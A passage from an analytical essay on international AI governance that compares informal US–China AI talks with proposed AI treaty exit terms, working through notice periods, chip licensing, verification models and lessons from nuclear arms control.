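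The most demanding commitments tend to be the least formal. The AI convention has an exit clause and a duty to report, but excludes defence. The understanding on military AI concerns the use of force by the two strongest AI powers, but has no agreed public text. Governments probably prefer informality for the same reason they keep notice periods short in arms-control treaties. A full treaty may be some way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control agreement for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

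### Do informal arrangements last longer?

An informal arrangement may last because it gives a new government no treaty to denounce. Unenforced principles are a poor target for a president who wants to show hostility to international bodies. The OECD principles have survived two changes of party in the White House. The American institute stayed in the international network under an administration that disliked the word "safety", which might have been harder if membership had required a treaty that critics could attack.

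The US–China talks have also survived some strain. They commit the two countries only to talking, which is easy to keep doing even during a dispute. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, three days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Shenzhen, and Xi went ahead with the meeting.

But informality doesn't protect an arrangement once a government notices it and wants to leave. The American list of January 2026 included informal groups such as the Freedom Online Coalition, in which governments co-ordinate policies on internet freedom. China has also suspended talks with the United States in protest, on climate in August 2022 after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations,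 a tariff dispute could stop it too.

Other arrangements have ended without an announcement. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides later spoke of a second round, but it had not taken place when Biden left office. Neither government withdrew from the talks, so they have no exact end date.

The same happened to a promise made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks from advanced AI would become severe, and hoped to discuss proposals before the next summit. The Paris statement nine months later contained no thresholds. Most press coverage was about the American and British refusal to sign it, and few people asked what had happened to the Seoul promise.

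Counting notices of withdrawal makes informal arrangements look more durable than they are. A researcher would find no notices for the Geneva talks or the Seoul promise and would have to record both as intact. The count also misses states that stay away from a treaty or stop complying with it, but it misses nearly all the ways states abandon political commitments. The claim that political commitments last longer than treaties is therefore difficult to test with the kind of data that political scientists have collected on formal organisations.

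Evidence so far suggests that contacts between officials last longer than promises to produce something. Testing institutes want to learn from one another whoever is president, and they can continue under a different name. A promise to agree on risk thresholds requires governments to settle a hard question by a set date, which they can let pass. Such a commitment needs a stated task, a deadline and someone whose job is to report the result.

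The voluntary accord that the White House reached with AI companies in September 2026 is easier to check than most AI agreements between states. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In February 2027 a journalist could ask each company for the name of its auditor. The next exchange in the US–China dialogue was also due by a set time, in November, but the governments had not specified what would count as an exchange. If the officials never met on the 27th, either side could still say that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen had counted.

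## Exit terms in proposed AI treaties

Researchers have drafted exit terms for a treaty that would limit advanced AI. Two detailed proposals differ on nearly every point. One would make a departing state wait a year and give up its AI chips, while the other would let it leave after four months and keep them.

### The two proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council.

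The draft bans new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), a little less than some well-known models of 2025 needed, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. It allows clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Finke assumes a similar limit on training but different members. In this scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed the treaty, but some states that could eventually build advanced AI have not.

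| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice period | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties before leaving | Remove or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None beyond the notice |
| After leaving | The others may use sanctions, sabotage or force to stop work on superintelligence | No special consequences |

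### Long notice or short notice

The notice periods differ because the proposals guard against different dangers. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country leaves and races towards superintelligence, others may follow. They therefore want barriers to leaving and enough time to dismantle the country's AI infrastructure before it leaves.

Finke recommends four months' notice, on the assumption that members cannot reliably foresee or prevent expansion by a country outside the agreement. In Finke's scenario, an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The members would then want to exceed the limit before the outsider caught up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, though the fastest planned one on the scale of a gigawatt should take twelve.

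Researchers at MIRI reject that assumption, arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter outsiders. The record of American export controls partly supports their argument. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful", although some buyers have obtained chips through third countries.

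An outsider's progress would also threaten all the members, so they could raise the limit together instead of leaving. The MIRI draft lets its technical body change the thresholds unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. A quick individual exit is useful mainly when members disagree about how dangerous the outsider is.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no capable outsider existed, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. That is weak support, because the naval treaty did have an exit. It bound its five members until the end of 1936, and any of them could end it then by giving two years' notice, as Japan did in December 1934. Finke also suggests that an outsider's progress might justify leaving under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers unforeseen changes of circumstances. But negotiators who had discussed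 outsiders could hardly claim not to have foreseen one.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that the other members need 12 months from the day of the notice to respond, for instance by building AI systems of their own. The departing state needs 4 months after its exit to build the system that the treaty forbids. Its lead in months is then:

lead = 12 − (notice period + 4)

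With four months' notice, the departing state finishes in month 8 and leads for four months. With twelve months' notice, it finishes in month 16, four months after the others are ready.

This calculation assumes that the departing state obeys the treaty until it leaves and that the others can start preparing immediately. The table shows what happens if either assumption fails.

| What the states do | Lead with 4 months' notice | Lead with 12 months' notice |
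|---|---|---|
| Departing state builds after exit; others prepare from the day of notice | 4 months | None |
| Departing state builds secretly from the day of notice; others prepare from the day of notice | 8 months | 8 months |
| Departing state builds after exit; others stay bound until the notice ends | 8 months | 8 months |
| Departing state builds secretly from the day of notice; others stay bound until the notice ends | 12 months | 20 months |

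A state that builds in secret has its system by month 4, however long the notice period is. If the other states cannot start until the notice ends, they are ready in month 16 under the short notice and month 24 under the long one, so the long notice harms the states it was supposed to protect.

A long notice period helps only if inspections continue until its last day and the other members are allowed to prepare in the meantime. A treaty could let them build facilities as soon as one member gives notice, while still forbidding them to exceed the training limit. Neither proposal's exit terms allow this.

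The same arithmetic supports Finke's short notice period when the departing state is responding to a threat. If an outsider needs 12 months to build its system, a member that gives four months' notice finishes four months before the outsider, while one that gives 12 months' notice finishes four months after.

### Disarming before departure

Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must spend the notice period helping the other states certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. It must either move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of its territory, into control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge they did not readily find withdrawal terms this strict in existing treaties.

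These terms would do more to prevent a dangerous lead than the twelve months' notice would. The state in the example needs only four months because it still has its chips. If it needed four years to obtain new ones, it would gain no lead even by leaving without notice.

But a government that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to disarm first. It would more probably break the treaty without leaving, or leave and keep the chips. For such cases, the draft lists "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members could use them as a last resort against any state working towards superintelligence, including one that had already left.

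The legal basis for using force is doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject its use against a distant or uncertain threat. States cannot escape the Charter's limits by signing another treaty, because the Charter prevails where the two conflict. The draft's precedent is the sanctions the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after the country had announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sanctions approved by the Council do not show that individual states may bomb a former member's data centres.

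Force is also least credible against the United States and China, the two countries whose exit would matter most. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the operations as narrow and targeted, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Both countries would also sit on the council that approves where a departing member's chips go. Challenge inspections of suspected sites require the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

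The terms are more credible for smaller states. A country that depends on the coalition for chips would lose access to them if it left and would have little prospect of making its own.

### A treaty with an end date

Finke's agreement would set up a new organisation to work out, during the five-year term, the conditions under which members could safely raise the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. An extension would presumably need every member's consent. If so, one member could end the agreement by refusing, without giving notice or naming an extraordinary event.

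A fixed term may still make early exits less likely. A government that is unhappy in the fourth year can wait for the agreement to expire and avoid the blame for leaving. But Finke recognises that AI companies expecting the agreement to lapse would prepare for that date. They could buy chips and build data centres in advance, then resume the race at once. They would also know when to lobby governments against renewal.

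The MIRI draft avoids this deadline but has no clear test for when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including years of success in making AI systems do what their developers intend. Finke examined a range of existing arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that specified what would count as success and so end the treaty. If members cannot tell when the restrictions will end, those that think the danger has passed may see withdrawal as their only way out.

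### Chips that need several governments' approval

A treaty could also discourage countries from leaving through the design of AI chips. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose giving each AI chip a security processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report what the chip was doing or stop it from working. One use would be to enforce an operating licence, a digitally signed permission that expires unless the authorities renew it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a variant in which each chip receives a budget of computation and needs a new licence once it has used that up.

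If renewing chip licences required signatures from several governments, a state could still leave lawfully, but the others could refuse to sign. If licences lasted three months, all the departing state's chips would stop working within three months of the refusal. Scher and colleagues mention this option and a cruder one, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

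The premise is that a state will not leave a treaty if leaving would mean losing its AI. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the most immediate objection to building verification into chips is the question of why leading AI nations would accept it. Licences would be a larger concession than verification, because a rival could switch off computers that a country's companies and public services rely on. If three governments issued licences by majority vote, two of them could threaten the third.

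As protections, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow small computations and uses the authorities had already approved as safe. A country behind in AI might also accept the system because it would gain a veto over the leader's progress. That gives China more reason to sign than the United States, which would have more to lose. American leaders would have more reason to sign if they came to fear the race more than they valued winning it.

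A departing state might also try to bypass the locks, since the chips would be on its own territory. It could tamper with them, use older chips that have no locks, or make new ones. Aarne and Petrie reply that no country can currently make the most advanced chips entirely by itself, so replacing them would take time and give the others a chance to react. Inspectors could also test one in every thousand new chips for sabotage. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 chips, this would catch at least one with a probability of 63 per cent:

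1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

For 100 compromised chips, the probability is only about 10 per cent. A software flaw would be worse, because a state might use it to unlock a very large number of chips at once. That state could then refuse to renew everyone else's licences, so the mechanism meant to prevent a breakout would increase the cheater's lead.

These licences are not ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies hardware-enforced licensing as still needing research and development. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on inspectors for chips already in use.

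### Data centres in third countries

Scher and colleagues also mention placing important AI facilities in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. This needs no new technology, but it assumes that the host would act against a great power and that the owner could not quickly replace what it lost.

Both assumptions are questionable. The owner could threaten the host or take its facilities back by force. It could also send copies of its AI models home before giving notice and run them on other chips. The United States and China would each have to trust the host not to favour the other and to protect the facilities from spies.

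A partial answer would be to move only the facilities used for the largest training runs abroad and leave everyday AI services at home. The two powers could also place their facilities in the same country, so that neither could attack the site without endangering its own property. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran similarly shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, but it kept thousands of centrifuges and rebuilt its stock after the deal broke down. Moving data centres abroad would be similarly ineffective if a state could still obtain enough chips at home.

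### Verification fast enough for an immediate response

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement may be more stable if the chips only report violations rather than prevent them. Each state would have near-real-time evidence of what the others' large clusters were doing. If one broke the rules, the others could drop their own restrictions immediately. A state could leave easily but would gain little advantage by doing so.

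They test this idea with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. Winning an AI race is worth *V*, and both losing it and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *r*, and the chance that the first state to break the agreement would win a race that avoided catastrophe is *p*. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if:

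*V* × (1 − *r*) × *p* < 1

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The agreement is then stable as long as *p* is below 0.74, so a state would gain from cheating only if it were about three-quarters sure of winning. Fast detection should keep *p* closer to one half. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, and a modest head start would be enough to tempt a state to cheat.

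With a high enough risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement never pays, even for a state that is sure to win. This happens when *r* exceeds 1 − 1/*V*, or one third when winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*V*, which is correct only when *V* is 2.)

The condition applies to a state that trusts its rival to stay. In a small extension of the model, suspicion makes the agreement more fragile. The extension keeps the same values for winning and catastrophe, and gives each side an even chance of winning if both cheat at the same time. If the first to cheat would win with a probability of 0.7, a state does better to cheat once it sees more than a 17 per cent chance that its rival is about to. If faster detection reduces the first cheater's probability of winning to 0.55, that threshold rises to 79 per cent, so the state can wait for evidence instead of acting on fear.

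A great power might refuse such close monitoring because it could reveal military or commercial secrets. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites research that found arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. Aarne and Petrie answer that the owner of the chips would always know what it was disclosing and could refuse. A refusal would alert the others. States have also accepted intrusive terms before. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

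Another objection is that governments may respond slowly even when they detect a violation quickly, as the Security Council did with North Korea. Under a verification-based AI agreement, a state would not need a council's permission to lift its own limits. But doing so would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent, with both sides holding large stocks of unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that such an agreement could collapse suddenly, but still judge it likely to be more stable than one based on locked chips, because a state that secretly defeated the locks could gain a long lead while its rivals remained restricted.

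### Stability over a long pause

Even fast verification may become less effective over time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in AI development by a leader and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. That catch-up time determines how long the leader has to respond to a secret advance.

Both countries continue to install computers during the pause, so the later a secret project starts, the faster it progresses. After two years, the catch-up time has fallen to less than six months. The countries need more and more monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than they gain from co-operating.

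| Assumption in Gan's example | How long co-operation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan applies this test to Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs could take place only in audited clusters. Even the longest period in the table is just over half the length of the five-year pause.

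The exact months deserve little weight, because Gan assumed the gains, the monitoring costs and the rate at which computing power grows. The direction of the result depends less on those assumptions. If computing power keeps growing, exit terms that were safe when states signed the treaty become less safe every year. In the earlier example, if the time needed to build the forbidden system falls from 4 months to 2, the departing state's lead under 4 months' notice rises from 4 months to 6.

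Members could slow this process by limiting how many chips they install. Aarne and Petrie list such a cap as an option and think governments could enforce it without special hardware by tracking the chip supply chain. The MIRI draft allows chip production to continue but bans research into more efficient chips. Reviewing the notice period every year or two would also help, though members that benefited from the old terms could resist changing them.

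### Which lessons from nuclear arms control apply

Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, inspectors could verify limits on large-scale AI training about as well as they had verified nuclear agreements. The comparison works best for advanced AI chips because, like nuclear material, they are expensive physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers and that inspectors can count.

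Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but all of those systems had replaced weaker ones. After Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments gave the IAEA wider powers. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that states can expand quickly when they are ready. This advice seems sound, although governments had decades to learn from mistakes in nuclear inspections and may have much less time with AI.

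North Korea cut the inspectors' seals before it announced its exit, so an AI treaty should protect inspectors' records even before a state gives formal notice. It could give members the right to respond as soon as a state blocks inspectors or disconnects monitoring equipment, even if that state has not announced its exit.

Nuclear experience is a poorer guide to the speed of technical change. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years, developers could match a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP with about 4 × 10²¹:

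10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

That is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any monitoring, and it would happen within the term of Finke's agreement. The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient training methods to prevent this. Such a ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. Finke's agreement limits only computation, so its members would have to lower the limit repeatedly to maintain the same protection.

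AI models are also easy to copy. A departing state that ships its uranium abroad no longer has it, but one that ships its chips abroad can keep its trained model files, and inspectors cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Aarne and Petrie note that a state might extract a powerful model by compromising just one chip. The state would still need many chips to run the model widely or train a better one, so removing the chips would slow it down but not erase all its progress.

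Governments run nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies own much of the technology that an AI treaty would restrict. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would have to remove or disable chips belonging to American companies before it could leave. It would need legal authority to do so and would probably have to compensate the owners under the Fifth Amendment. The companies' staff would also keep their knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and they propose interviewing some of them and monitoring where they work. They cite a centre set up in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. An AI treaty could fund similar jobs, but those jobs would have to compete with the salaries that companies could offer as soon as a government gave notice to leave.
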